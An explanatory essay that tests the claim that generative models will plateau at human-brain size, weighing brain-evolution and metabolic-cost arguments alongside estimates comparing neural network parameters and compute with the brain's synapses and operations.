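# Will generative models stop improving at human-brain size? Scaling, brain evolution and metabolic cost

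## The argument for a plateau at brain size, and the reply from metabolic cost

Generative models are programs that learn from large collections of examples to produce new text, images, sound or code. Most are artificial neural networks, which are loosely inspired by nerve cells and consist of many simple arithmetic units joined by adjustable connections. Developers have made these networks much larger over the years, and the larger ones have tended to do better.

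The plateau argument predicts that generative models will stop improving once a network is about as complex as a human brain, because evolution stopped enlarging the human brain and so there was probably nothing more to gain from size. The main reply, the metabolic-cost account, is that brain tissue uses a great deal of energy, and the human brain settled at the size where the survival and reproduction gained from a little more brain only just offset the extra food it needed. On that account, the size of the human brain is evidence about how much brain a large ape could feed. Whether it is also evidence about a limit on computation depends on steps that the short version of the argument skips.

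### What it means for a model to improve

GPT-3, a text model that OpenAI released in May 2020, is long out of date but makes a simple example. It has 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that set how strongly each unit affects the next. OpenAI trained it on text from the internet. In training, the network predicts the next piece of a text, and a program compares the prediction with what came next and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the prediction better. OpenAI didn't train the network separately in translation or arithmetic, but it could do some of both when a user showed it a few examples, as the essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* described that year.

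Researchers measure progress by the loss, the model's average prediction error on text it has not seen. One common unit is bits per character, roughly the extra information someone would need, on average, to get from the model's guess to the actual character. *The Scaling Hypothesis* describes how the loss of an imaginary model falls as it learns. The loss starts at eight bits per character and drops to about five once the model has learned how often each letter occurs. It reaches three or four when the model has learned which words exist and how punctuation works, and at around two the model's sentences start to make sense. People predicting text in the same way get to about 0.7.

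As a model's loss falls, further reductions get smaller but no less important. A model that chooses "he" or "she" at random after a woman's name has a loss less than 0.02 bits per character higher than one that always chooses correctly, but any reader would notice the difference at once. So a loss curve can look almost flat while the model is still acquiring abilities that matter to its users.

A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to the losses of many networks of different sizes. Each tenfold increase in parameters, with data and computation to match, lowers the loss by a roughly constant fraction. The formula predicts only the loss, not which abilities will appear at a given loss.

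A fixed amount of computation also has to be divided between network size and training data. A developer can train a big network on little text or a smaller one on more text, and the split that gives the lowest loss lies somewhere between the extremes. Choosing that split is called compute-optimal training, and DeepMind's Chinchilla paper gave a rule for it. In *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, a 2023 podcast interview, Dwarkesh Patel compared network size and the amount of training data to an animal's brain size and the length of its childhood. The comparison matters for the plateau argument because it means that a brain could gain little from extra neurons simply for lack of experience to train them on.

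### The four premises

Written out in full, the plateau argument runs as follows.

1. Artificial networks will reach the size of the human brain in some relevant measure.
2. Evolution stopped enlarging the human brain.
3. It stopped because more brain no longer gave more ability.
4. Artificial networks share the brain's curve of returns, so that their ability levels off at the same size.

Therefore generative models will stop improving near that size.

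The usual measure for premise 1 compares a model's parameters with the brain's synapses, the connections between nerve cells. A human brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses or more, several hundred times the number of parameters in GPT-3. It is still unclear how good that comparison is, but engineers can at least make the premise true by building a big enough model.

Premise 2 is less secure than it sounds, though most parties to the debate grant it in some form. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a technical report on how much intelligence increases with added resources, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) pointed out that Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans, and that some people have larger-than-average heads even though their mothers survived childbirth. He concluded that there has been no strong selection for larger brains, as such, in very recent evolutionary history.

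The argument depends mostly on premises 3 and 4. Premise 3 has serious defenders, including Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience on the forum LessWrong. He has argued that brains are probably near an asymptotic limit, a size toward which growth flattens out, partly because whales and elephants stopped at neuron counts not very far from ours. He ties ability to the total computation spent on learning, expects digital minds to gain mainly in speed, and does not predict that AI must stall. But anyone defending premise 3 would need his reading of the animal record.

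An older argument for the same premise is based on the physics of brain tissue. *Biological limits to information processing in the human brain*, by Cochrane, Winter and Hardwick, argues that the size of nerve fibres and blood vessels limits how much information a brain can store and process, and puts the maximum effective diameter of the human brain at around 10 to 20 centimetres. Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* also asks whether intelligence built from neurons has a physical limit.

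If Cochrane and his colleagues are right, premise 3 is true or close to it, but premise 4 is doubtful, because a computer chip has no blood vessels and does not send its signals along nerve fibres. To keep both premises, a defender needs a limit that brains have reached but that comes from thinking itself, or at least from networks in general. Cannell offers one candidate, the conjecture that a single mind can only do so much through one largely serial set of senses and muscles.

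### Shulman's version of the reply

On the metabolic-cost account, premise 3 is false because evolution stopped enlarging the brain for a different reason. Carl Shulman, then a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave one of the fuller statements of this account when Patel asked him why, if intelligence is so powerful, humans had not evolved to be much more intelligent.

Shulman answered that the costs and benefits of a larger brain look closely balanced even in recent history. The brain uses about 20 percent of the body's energy, and more in young children. That energy could instead have gone to the immune system, at a time when infectious disease killed a very large proportion of people, or to the muscles used to throw a spear. Saving the energy would also have helped, because a body that needs a fifth less food is much more likely to survive a famine.

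He also described an evolutionary tradeoff unrelated to calories. New harmful mutations arise in every generation, and the more a mutation reduces survival and reproduction, the faster natural selection removes it. If resistance to malaria improves a hunter-gatherer's chances more than being slightly cleverer does, selection first removes the mutations that weaken resistance, while those that slightly impair the brain linger.

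Shulman then estimated how much ability a doubling of brain size would add. Among living people, brain size correlates with cognitive ability at about 0.25 to 0.3, where 0 is no relation and 1 is a perfect match. The standard deviation of brain size, a measure of how much people typically differ, is around 10 percent. Shulman counted a doubling as about eight standard deviations, which at a correlation of 0.25 would raise ability by two standard deviations, roughly the distance from an average person to the top 2 or 3 percent. The doubled brain would use the equivalent of 40 percent of the body's current energy use, and Shulman judged the gain too modest to justify that.

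These figures are an illustration at best. They extrapolate a correlation found among normal brains to a brain twice the normal size, and the correlation may not be causal. Yudkowsky lists childhood nutrition and resistance to parasites among the things that could produce it. Still, the example shows how premise 3 could fail. In Shulman's calculation, a bigger brain thinks better by a fair amount, but the benefit to the animal doesn't justify the extra food it needs.

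Patel applied this argument to machines, and Shulman agreed. Neural networks face no predators while they learn, and developers train them directly for ability, so the pressures that kept other animals' brains small do not apply. Patel concluded that networks "should just continue to become very smart". The metabolic-cost account does not support a conclusion that strong. If energy explains why brains stopped growing, then the fact that they stopped is no longer evidence of a computational ceiling, meaning a size beyond which added neurons or parameters bring no further ability. Such a ceiling could still exist, and finding out would require other evidence.

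Shulman also made a separate argument against premise 4, based on the Chinchilla rule. He said that under this rule, a network the size of a human brain ought to have many millions of years of education. No animal lives that long, so animals are badly undertrained for their size, though he thought they learn more efficiently than current models do. If he is right, the returns on extra neurons in an animal would diminish early because the animal runs short of experience, and the returns for a machine with far more data need not diminish as early. The argument is weak because DeepMind derived the rule from artificial networks, and nobody has shown that it holds for brains.

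### Two returns and one observation

Yudkowsky supplies the distinction that makes the dispute easier to see. A larger brain raises an animal's fitness in two steps. More neurons bring more ability, which is the cognitive return on size. More ability then brings more surviving offspring, which is the fitness return on cognition. For a small addition to the brain, the two multiply:

fitness gained per added neuron = ability gained per added neuron × fitness gained per unit of added ability

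Either the fitness return on cognition or the cognitive return on brain size can fall. Hunters who already outwit the average deer catch no more deer by becoming cleverer, so their fitness return on cognition has fallen. Yudkowsky's other example is a meal that needs one bun and one hot dog, where each further hot dog takes more labour than the last. Even free buns would hardly raise the number of meals. Similarly, one part of a brain that scales badly could hold back all the others, which would lower the cognitive return on size. Great ability also doesn't reliably lead to more offspring. For example, John von Neumann, reputedly one of the cleverest people who ever lived, had one child.

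The evolutionary record shows only the combined result of these steps, which is whether brains got larger. The lack of recent growth puts an upper bound on how much a larger brain would have increased the number of offspring, but, as Yudkowsky writes, it does not reveal how much of that bound is due to each step. Under Premise 3, the whole shortfall comes from the cognitive return, while Shulman attributes much of it to the fitness return and the metabolic cost, and brain size alone is consistent with both explanations.

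Brain growth is more informative than its absence, because growth requires larger brains to add ability and that ability to add fitness, while growth can stop if either gain is small. Human brains grew to three to four times the size of chimpanzee brains even though every added gram required energy, so Yudkowsky infers that both gains were substantial over the course of human evolution. He attributes most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees to better algorithms, the procedures that neural circuits carry out, rather than to brain size.

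That growth also weakens the case for inferring a limit on useful brain size from the point where brains stopped growing. Our ancestors once had brains about as large as a chimpanzee's. An observer at that time, reasoning as the plateau argument does, would have put the limit at a third or less of the size that later proved useful. On Shulman's account, larger brains became more worthwhile because language and teaching let each individual learn far more with the same brain, while hunting and cooking helped to feed a larger one.

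Premise 3 has a further problem if taken literally. Neurons use energy, so selection should stop enlarging a brain when the fitness gained from the next neuron falls to the fitness lost by supplying its energy. At that point the gain is still above zero, so the last neurons added were still improving ability. The only exception would be a sudden drop, where added neurons are worth the energy they use up to a certain size and worth nothing just beyond it. Such a drop is possible. It is also possible that the gain declines steeply and reaches zero at a brain only slightly larger than ours, and a defender of Cannell's view could reasonably argue for that. But neither follows from the fact that selection stopped enlarging the brain.

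### Three meanings of "stop improving"

The conclusion of the plateau argument is also ambiguous. "Models will stop improving" can mean that further size brings no gain, that each added parameter brings a smaller gain than the one before, or that the gains continue but cost more than they are worth. People often use evidence for one of these claims to support another.

Gains shrink as these models grow, whatever their size. Suppose, for illustration, that each tenfold increase in parameters cuts the loss by a tenth. Going from one billion parameters to ten billion takes nine billion extra parameters. Going from one trillion to ten trillion takes nine trillion extra for the same proportional cut, so each added parameter reduces the loss by less than a thousandth as much. But the gain never reaches zero, and nothing special happens at 100 trillion parameters. Shrinking gains are therefore not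 a sign that the plateau is near, because the scaling laws have implied them from the start.

A computational ceiling is a much stronger claim, and premises 3 and 4 depend on it. With such a ceiling, however much a developer scaled up a model, either its loss would stop falling or its abilities would stop improving even as the loss fell. *The Scaling Hypothesis* distinguished this from the question of cost when it assessed GPT-3. It found that the model had reached neither a size where gains effectively halt nor one where further gains would require increases far beyond what anyone could manage. That assessment covered one model in 2020, at a small fraction of brain scale, so it could not settle what happens near 100 trillion parameters.

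Even if ability rises with brain size in the same way for two animals, a larger brain can be worth the extra energy for one that cooks its food but not for one that struggles to find enough. If the metabolic-cost account is correct, the human brain stopped growing when further gains in ability no longer justified the energy they required. AI developers may also reach a point where further gains aren't worthwhile, but that point will depend on chips, electricity and what customers will pay. The limits of a hunter-gatherer's diet give no reason to expect it near human-brain size.

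## What human-brain complexity means for a neural network

Testing premise 1 of the plateau argument requires knowing when a network has reached the size of a human brain, which depends heavily on what one counts. The largest published models are still thousands of times smaller than a brain by some measures, but networks had probably overtaken the brain on at least one measure by 2024.

### Neurons and synapses in a human brain

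The usual figure for the human brain is 86 billion neurons. Suzana Herculano-Houzel, a neuroscientist whose laboratory helped produce that figure, describes the counting method in a chapter of *In the Light of Evolution* (2013). Researchers break brain tissue into a suspension of loose cell nuclei and count the nuclei in samples of it. They distinguish neurons from other cells by staining for a protein found in most neurons.

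The figure of 86 billion neurons comes from only four brains, all from men aged 50 to 71. In *Eighty-six billion and counting*, Goriely (2024) reconstructed the four counts, which ranged from 79 to 95 billion. He calculated that, with so few brains, the true average for men of that age could be anywhere from 73 to 99 billion. Roberto Lent's group later used the same method on the brains of five women aged 71 to 84 and got an average of 67 billion, with a plausible range of 61 to 73 billion. Goriely concluded that nobody knows how many neurons the human brain has. In *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, Lent (2025) defended the familiar figure but recommended caution in using it.

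This dispute hardly matters to the plateau argument, because the highest and lowest of these figures differ by less than a factor of two, and most of the other quantities in the comparison are far less certain.

About 16 billion of the neurons, or 19 percent, are in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer that handles much of perception, language and planning. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a 2024 review, compares three studies with averages of 10, 16.5 and 21 billion, and individuals within each study differed by a factor of two or more. Sixteen billion is more than the 6 to 11 billion that *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* gives for whales or elephants. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, has most of the remaining human neurons, about four for each one in the cortex.

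Synapses are much harder to count. *Total regional and global number of synapses in the human brain neocortex* (2001) reports an average of 164 trillion in the neocortex, which makes up nearly all of the human cortex. Researchers counted synapses under an electron microscope in small blocks of tissue from the brains of five young men, then multiplied the density by the volume of the neocortex. A later study found about 150 trillion, according to *Number of synapses in cortex*, an entry in BioNumbers, a Harvard database of biological measurements. A second BioNumbers entry gives 360 trillion, but that total assumes 29,800 synapses per neuron, and a note in the entry says this number does not appear in the study cited for it.

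A newer check comes from a piece of human cortex half the size of a grain of rice, described in Google Research's *Ten years of neuroscience at Google yields maps of human brain*. Software traced about 16,000 neurons and 150 million synapses in it, or roughly 9,400 synapses per neuron. Multiplying that by 16 billion cortical neurons again gives 150 trillion synapses. The agreement is partly luck, since one fragment can't represent the whole cortex. *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex*, for instance, assumes 660 million synapses per cubic millimetre, about four times the density in Google's fragment.

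For the whole brain, Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, uses a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion synapses. In *Scale of the Human Brain*, AI Impacts estimates about 100 trillion and suspects a mistake in the widely repeated figure of 700 trillion, which is obtained by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 7,000 synapses each. That suspicion seems right, because BioNumbers' *Number of synapses in cerebral cortex* gives 7,000 as the average for neurons in the neocortex, while most of the brain's neurons are small cells in the cerebellum that receive only a few connections. The best single figure is probably around 150 trillion, though it could be several times too low.

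### Why a parameter is not a synapse

If one parameter were equivalent to one synapse, a network would need about 150 trillion parameters to match the brain. The comparison has some basis, because parameters and synapses both determine how strongly one unit affects another. But there are several reasons to doubt the one-to-one ratio, some suggesting that a network would need more parameters and others that it would need fewer.

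A computer can use one parameter in many places. A convolutional network, a common design for image recognition, finds edges by sliding a small grid of numbers across the image. A three-by-three grid has nine parameters, and the program applies them at about 50,000 positions in an image of 224 by 224 pixels. The visual cortex can't copy a synapse from one place to another, so it needs separate synapses to find the same kind of edge in each part of the visual field. A brain could therefore need about 450,000 synapses to do what the network does with nine parameters.

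Language models also apply the same parameters to every token (a word or part of a word), and they can process thousands of tokens of a prompt at once. But a brain also reuses its synapses from one word to the next, so the saving is probably smaller than in vision.

A single parameter count is misleading even for an artificial network if it is a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model contains many alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small part of the network picks a few of them for each token. Mistral Large 4, a model from the French developer Mistral AI, has 1.05 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion (less than 5 percent) for any one token. The total is a better measure of how much the model can store, and the number used per token is a better measure of how much computation it does for each one.

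Comparing the model's 49 billion active parameters with all of the brain's synapses understates the model's relative size, because the brain also uses only some of its synapses at a time. Carlsmith thinks the average neuron most plausibly fires between once a second and once every ten seconds, so at any moment most synapses carry no signal.

A neuron may also do more than an artificial unit, which adds up its weighted inputs and applies a simple function to the sum. In *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2021) built a detailed computer simulation of one type of neuron from a rat's cortex and trained artificial networks to predict, to the millisecond, when it would fire. This took a network five to eight layers deep. When they removed one type of receptor from the simulated cell, a single hidden layer was enough, which suggests that most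 of the complexity comes from how inputs interact along the cell's branches.

This result could raise the threshold enormously. Carlsmith, working from an earlier version of the paper, calculated that imitating every neuron this way could take about 10²¹ arithmetic operations per second, a million times his central estimate for the brain. But the experiment measured how hard it is to copy a simulated neuron precisely, and nobody knows how much of that precision a brain needs to think. Carlsmith points out that estimating a computer's power from the computation needed to simulate its components could likewise give a figure far above what the machine can do.

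Another objection to the simple count is that a language model doesn't have to do most of what a brain does. It doesn't control muscles or keep a heart beating, and a text-only model doesn't see. Two regions long associated with language, Broca's area and Wernicke's area, cover about three of the 50 or so areas on a standard map of the cortex. If those three areas were of average size, they would contain about 6 percent of the cortex's neurons, or roughly a billion.

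At 1,000 synapses per neuron, a low figure sometimes used in this comparison, the language areas would have about a trillion synapses, and Mistral Large 4 would already match them. At the 9,400 per neuron in Google's fragment, they would have about nine trillion. Either way, the gap shrinks to a factor of ten or less. But comparing models with only the language areas understates the gap. People also use the rest of the brain when they talk about what they have seen, done or worked out, and current models write computer programs and solve mathematical problems, which goes well beyond what the language areas do.

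### Measuring in bits

Parameters and synapses are different sorts of things, so one could instead compare how much information each can hold. In *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, Bartol and colleagues (2015) looked for pairs of synapses that connect the same two cells in a rat's hippocampus, a region important for memory. Two such synapses have received the same signals, so any difference in their size is probably noise. The synapses in each pair were very similar in size, and the researchers used this to estimate that a synapse can have about 26 distinguishable strengths, or 4.7 bits of information.

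If human synapses are similar, 150 trillion of them could hold about 700 trillion bits, or 88 terabytes. A network that stores each parameter as a 16-bit number, as developers often do, would fill 88 terabytes at about 44 trillion parameters. That lowers the threshold by a factor of three or four.

A parameter can take up 16 bits of storage without learning 16 bits of information. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on random strings, which a model can predict only by memorising them, and found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a network would need roughly 200 trillion parameters to match the brain's capacity. Bits are a more principled unit than raw counts, but using them gives a threshold close to the one from counting synapses.

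### Measuring in operations per second

Carlsmith wrote a report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy on how much computation would be enough to do what a brain does. He measured computation in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each of which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers. He consulted more than 30 experts and gave most weight to an estimate based on the brain's signalling.

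The calculation multiplies the number of synapses in the brain by how often each carries a signal. With 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses and a firing rate of 0.1 to 1 per second, signals cross synapses 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ times a second. Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 operations for each crossing, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. One operation is enough for a simple model of how a signal affects the receiving cell, and the higher figures allow for complications. He separately allows 100 to a million operations per second for determining when each neuron fires, which gives the same total range, and he thinks it plausible that learning fits within that range too.

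He concluded that, with the right software, 10¹⁵ operations per second are more likely than not enough to match human performance. He put the chance that more than 10²¹ are needed at under 10 percent.

Other methods give a wider spread. One starts with the retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye, and scales up to the whole brain. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, assumed that the retina detects edges and motion, and his estimate scales up to between 10¹² and 10¹⁵ calculations per second. Artificial networks that predict the firing of retinal cells imply 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰. Carlsmith considers the higher figures only weak evidence that his own range is too low, partly because those networks may use far more computation than the retina's function requires.

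None of these numbers is the amount of computation that a brain "equals". Carlsmith compares the problem to replacing a steel bridge with a brick one. An engineer can work out how many bricks would be enough for a bridge that does the same job, but no number of bricks is equivalent to the steel bridge. A better design might also need fewer bricks. The claim that networks plateau at the size of a brain depends on such an equivalence, which Carlsmith's estimates don't provide.

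Estimates of the brain's computing power can still be converted into a rough network size. A language model performs about two operations per active parameter for each token. If it produces 50 tokens a second for one user, it performs about 100 operations a second for each active parameter, so 10¹⁵ operations per second corresponds to 10 trillion active parameters. Across Carlsmith's main range, the equivalent network size runs from 100 billion to a quadrillion active parameters.

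A drawback of this measure is that it depends on speed. Running the same model twice as fast halves the threshold, although the model itself is unchanged. Ten graphics chips that cost about $10,000 each in 2020 could together perform up to 10¹⁵ operations per second. By Carlsmith's central estimate, about $100,000 of hardware therefore had a brain's processing power before the first widely used chatbots appeared. In the full report, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, he warns that such a machine would also need enough memory, fast enough connections and software that nobody had written.

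### Measuring in training computation

None of these measures of size includes how much a network has learned. A person's brain running at 10¹⁵ operations per second would perform 10²⁴ operations in a billion seconds, or about 32 years. Carlsmith's wider range of speeds gives 10²² to 10²⁶.

Developers passed the central estimate for a person's first 32 years some time ago. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta used 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train the largest Llama 3.1 model. That is 38 times the central estimate, though still below the top of the range. The model has 405 billion parameters, less than a three-hundredth of the number of synapses in the brain.

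Total computation is arguably the fairest single measure, because a small network trained for a long time can do better than a large one trained briefly. If it is the right measure and the central estimate is about right, networks had already passed the human brain by 2024, and any plateau at that point should have appeared. A defender of the plateau argument could reasonably reply that a child is born with wiring shaped by hundreds of millions of years of evolution, and that a fair count would include some of that work. Including it would raise the threshold, but nobody knows how to calculate by how much.

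### Where current models stand

Mistral AI's figures from October 2026 make Mistral Large 4 one of the larger models whose size is public, but earlier models had already reached its total parameter count. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, released Kimi K2 in July 2025 with about a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token. In 2021, Google researchers described Switch-C, a mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion parameters, which they later released. All three are open-weight models, so anyone can download the parameters and count them.

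OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish parameter counts for their leading models, so outsiders sometimes estimate them from prices and how fast the models produce text. In December 2024, Ege Erdil of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, used this approach to estimate that GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion. Those models are long out of date, so the estimates are weak evidence of the size of the companies' current models. They still suggest that a developer's best model needn't be its largest, since running costs also affect the size a company chooses.

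Mistral Large 4 is therefore a convenient test case. The table compares it with a human brain on three measures. The main estimates assume that the brain has 150 trillion synapses and performs 10¹⁵ operations per second. The ranges in the last column assume 100 trillion to a quadrillion synapses and 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second.

| Measure | Human brain | Mistral Large 4 | How many times larger the brain is |
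|---|---|---|---|
| All parameters against synapses | 150 trillion | 1.05 trillion | about 140 (95 to 950) |
| Active parameters against synapses | 150 trillion | 49 billion | about 3,000 (2,000 to 20,000) |
| Operations per second, at 50 tokens a second | 10¹⁵ | 4.9 × 10¹² | about 200 (2 to 20,000) |

The answers range from 2 to 20,000, a factor of 10,000. Using the 10²¹ operations that the single-neuron experiment could suggest, the brain would be about 200 million times larger than the model. Compared with the brain's language areas alone, the model would be between a ninth of their size and about equal to them.

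The prediction that models will stall at "human-brain size" is very hard to test because brain size can be measured in different ways. If progress slows at ten trillion parameters, a defender can say that the network had reached the brain's size in operations. If progress continues, the defender can switch to synapses and say that the threshold is still ahead. To make the prediction testable, defenders have to choose the measure beforehand and explain why ability should level off at that quantity.

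The most common comparison is between parameters and synapses, and by that measure one network has already reached the threshold, though only in a narrow sense. In *BaGuaLu*, Ma, He and colleagues (2022) described a system for training very large models on a Chinese supercomputer with more than 37 million processor cores. They trained a model with 14.5 trillion parameters at over 10¹⁸ operations per second. They also showed that the system could run training on a model with 174 trillion parameters, a number they compared to the number of synapses in a human brain.

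The larger run tested the computer system, showing that it could hold 174 trillion parameters, divide them among its processors and update them. The network was a mixture of experts, so only a small share of the parameters processed any one token. The researchers did not train it to completion or compare its abilities with those of smaller models. A network that has barely begun training can do very little at any size. BaGuaLu makes premise 1 true on the synapse count, but it provides no evidence about whether a fully trained brain-scale model would do better than a smaller one.

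## How a trade-off between fitness and energy sets brain size

BaGuaLu does not show what a fully trained brain-scale model could do, so the plateau argument has to rely on the history of brains. Premise 3 of that argument is that brains stopped growing because more brain no longer gave more ability. The metabolic-cost account instead explains this history by a trade-off, in which an animal that gains in one trait loses in another. Such explanations are routine in biology, and Garland (2014), in *Trade-offs*, describes the idea as one of the primary tools for understanding how traits evolve together.

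### What the brain costs

The human brain makes up only about 2 percent of the body's weight but uses 20 percent of its energy at rest. The share is far higher in newborns. Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* puts it at 65 percent, and Bostrom and Sandberg's book chapter on enhancing human abilities, *The Wisdom of Nature* (2008), puts it at 60. The cortex uses about four fifths of its energy for communication.

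According to Bostrom and Sandberg, the brain, heart, gut, kidneys and liver together use 70 percent of basal metabolism, the energy a body needs just to stay alive. An animal with a larger brain must either use less energy in the rest of its body or find more food, which also takes time and energy.

The immune system competes for the same energy. A fever raises a person's metabolic rate by about 13 percent for each degree Celsius, so a two-degree fever uses more energy, while it lasts, than the whole brain. Children fighting an infection break down and rebuild their proteins 70 percent faster than usual, even when malnourished. People whose bodies responded less strongly to infection would save energy, but more of them would die of disease.

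According to Yudkowsky, competition between organs for energy should end when one more unit of energy would add the same fitness in each. Cells throughout the body run on the same energy-carrying molecule, ATP, so energy that one organ saves is available to the others. Suppose one more unit would add 0.3 units of fitness in the immune system but only 0.2 in the brain. Animals that moved a unit from the brain to the immune system would gain 0.1, and selection would favour them. With each further unit moved, the immune system would gain less and the brain would lose more, until the gain and the loss were equal.

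This equality applies only to the last unit of energy. An animal with no brain would die, so the first units spent on its brain add far more to its fitness than the last. The account also assumes a rough equilibrium, in which selection has had enough time to adjust the organs to the animal's conditions.

### A small model of brain size

A simple model shows why the final size is hard to interpret. Let B be brain size, with today's human brain at 1. Suppose that the brain's benefit to fitness is 20 ln B and that feeding it lowers fitness by 20B. The natural logarithm, ln, rises more and more slowly as B grows. One unit is the fitness a body loses by giving up 1 percent of its resting energy. The benefit is zero for today's brain only because the scale starts there.

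At brain size B, a small increase in size adds benefit at a rate of 20/B and cost at a rate of 20. These rates are equal at B = 1, so that is the best size. A smaller brain would gain by growing and a larger one by shrinking. Benefit keeps rising beyond B = 1, but more slowly than cost. Doubling the brain from that size would add 13.9 units of benefit and 20 units of cost.

Now suppose that energy becomes ten times easier to obtain, so that the energy term falls to 2B, while the benefit of thinking stays the same. The two rates are then equal where 20/B = 2, so the best size moves to B = 10.

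A very different benefit curve fits today's brain equally well. Suppose the benefit rises by 40 for each unit of brain up to B = 1 and is flat beyond that. At a cost of 20 per unit, each addition up to B = 1 brings twice as much benefit as cost, and any further addition brings only cost. The best size is again 1. It stays at 1 if the cost falls to 2 per unit, because additions beyond B = 1 still bring no benefit.

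A levelling curve lies between these two and is probably closer to what Jacob Cannell means when he says that brains are near an asymptotic limit. On such a curve, the benefit keeps rising, but past a certain size there is little left to gain. In the table's version, the benefit of adding a little more brain halves with every increase of about 0.14 in B. All possible growth beyond today's size would then add only 4 units of benefit.

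| Cost per unit of brain | Best size, logarithmic curve | Best size, levelling curve | Best size, flat-topped curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 1 |
| 20 (today) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 1.14 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 1.46 | 1 |

When energy is as hard to obtain as it is today, all three curves give the same best brain size, so we can't tell from human brain size alone whether a trade-off or a ceiling set it. The curves differ in how much the best size changes when energy becomes easier or harder to obtain, and that change indicates how close the ceiling is.

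The test can rule out a ceiling more easily than it can establish one. If brains grow when energy becomes easier to get, the benefit of a larger brain was still rising at the old size. If they don't grow, the benefit may be flat, but the curve measures fitness, not ability, and could be flat because cleverer hunters had no more deer to catch. Another constraint, such as more dangerous births, could also keep brains the same size however plentiful food became.

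Looking at rich countries today wouldn't test this either, because food has been plentiful there for only a few generations. Bostrom and Sandberg point out that people haven't had time to adapt fully to modern conditions, and that in many modern societies people with higher IQs have fewer children. Comparing species with different energy supplies comes closer to the right experiment.

The model oversimplifies how the body feeds a brain. With a fixed food supply, a small brain might use only energy that the body can easily spare, while a larger one might also use energy that the heart needs. The loss of fitness would then rise faster than linearly with brain size. Making energy easier to obtain would increase the optimal brain size less on the logarithmic curve, and it would still have no effect on the flat-topped curve.

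### Why more efficient brains grew larger

Human evolution offers some evidence about the shape of the curve, because brains and the algorithms running in them changed together. Yudkowsky imagines a mutation that lets a brain do the same work on 19 percent of the body's energy instead of 20. The animal can then grow a slightly smaller brain and use less energy, or it can use the freed energy, and perhaps more, for extra thinking.

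Which one is better depends on how much extra thinking is worth. Someone whose rooms are already as bright as they want will spend less on lighting when bulbs become more efficient. But someone who kept their rooms dim because light was expensive may install so many new bulbs that their bill goes up. Economists use the term Jevons paradox for the way that making a resource more efficient to use can increase the total amount people spend on it.

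Yudkowsky argues that if extra thinking had been worth little to our ancestors, or if extra neurons had added little thinking, better algorithms should have made their brains smaller. Their brains grew instead, so he thinks both returns were substantial.

To test this argument in the small model, suppose that better algorithms double the thinking that each gram of brain does. On the flat-topped curve, half the brain now does all the useful thinking, so the best size falls to 0.5. On the logarithmic curve, the benefit rises by 13.9 at every size, but the gain from adding another gram is unchanged, so the best size stays the same. Better algorithms of this kind enlarge the brain only if returns diminish more slowly than on a logarithmic curve. For example, if the benefit rose with the square root of the thinking done, doubling the efficiency would double the best size.

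The growth of human brains probably doesn't rule out the logarithmic curve, although it would rule out even that curve if only algorithms had changed. Hunting and cooking may also have made energy easier to get, and language may have made each bit of thinking more valuable. On the logarithmic curve, if the value of thinking rises fourfold relative to the fitness lost per unit of energy used, brain size does too, even if efficiency stays the same.

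A better algorithm could also change how many neurons a brain can use. If an early ape's neural circuits could use only so many neurons, a new arrangement might have let them use more. Yudkowsky thinks that improved algorithms did raise the return on added neurons, and says there is "no calculable constant threshold to be crossed" by adding hardware. This is a problem for the plateau argument, because even if the human brain is at the limit for its own algorithms, a network running different ones could have a higher or lower limit.

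He acknowledges that brains grew as their algorithms improved, so the fossils don't show how much a larger brain would have gained with the same algorithms. The plateau argument depends on that quantity. He also doubts that one can conclude much from brains having grown only fourfold, and says he knows "relatively little" about increased size as a kind of investment.

Recent history is the part of the record most favorable to premise 3. Yudkowsky considers it plausible that returns have levelled off enough that efficiency gains have lately reduced the brain's energy use instead of increasing its size. People needn't have become less intelligent, since a smaller brain with better algorithms can think as well as a larger one. But if he is right, either the fitness gained from better thinking or the improvement in thinking gained from more neurons has fallen a good deal since the period of rapid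 brain growth. A ceiling would produce that pattern, and so would a way of life in which slightly better planning no longer saved many lives.

### What a doubled brain would gain

In Patel's interview, Shulman roughly estimates that doubling the size of the brain would raise ability by about two standard deviations and double the brain's energy use. To supply that energy, a person would have to eat a fifth more, and the brain would then use a third of the body's energy. Without the extra food, the rest of the body would have to run on a quarter less energy.

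The gain comes from multiplying eight standard deviations of brain size by a correlation of 0.25, which is the usual way to predict one trait from another. People one standard deviation above average in brain size are, on average, about a quarter of a standard deviation above average in ability.

Shulman's figure of eight standard deviations for a doubling of brain size is approximate. If a standard deviation is 10 percent of the average brain, doubling takes ten standard deviations. If each standard deviation instead multiplies brain size by 1.1, it takes about seven. With a correlation of 0.25, the predicted IQ gain is about 1.8 to 2.5 standard deviations, or 27 to 38 points on a scale where one standard deviation is 15 points.

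The choice of correlation matters about as much. Shulman used 0.25, and Bostrom and Sandberg used 0.33. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021), an updated version of their chapter, uses 0.4, which would raise the gain to between three and four standard deviations. All three values give some gain, but nowhere near enough to produce a fundamentally different kind of mind.

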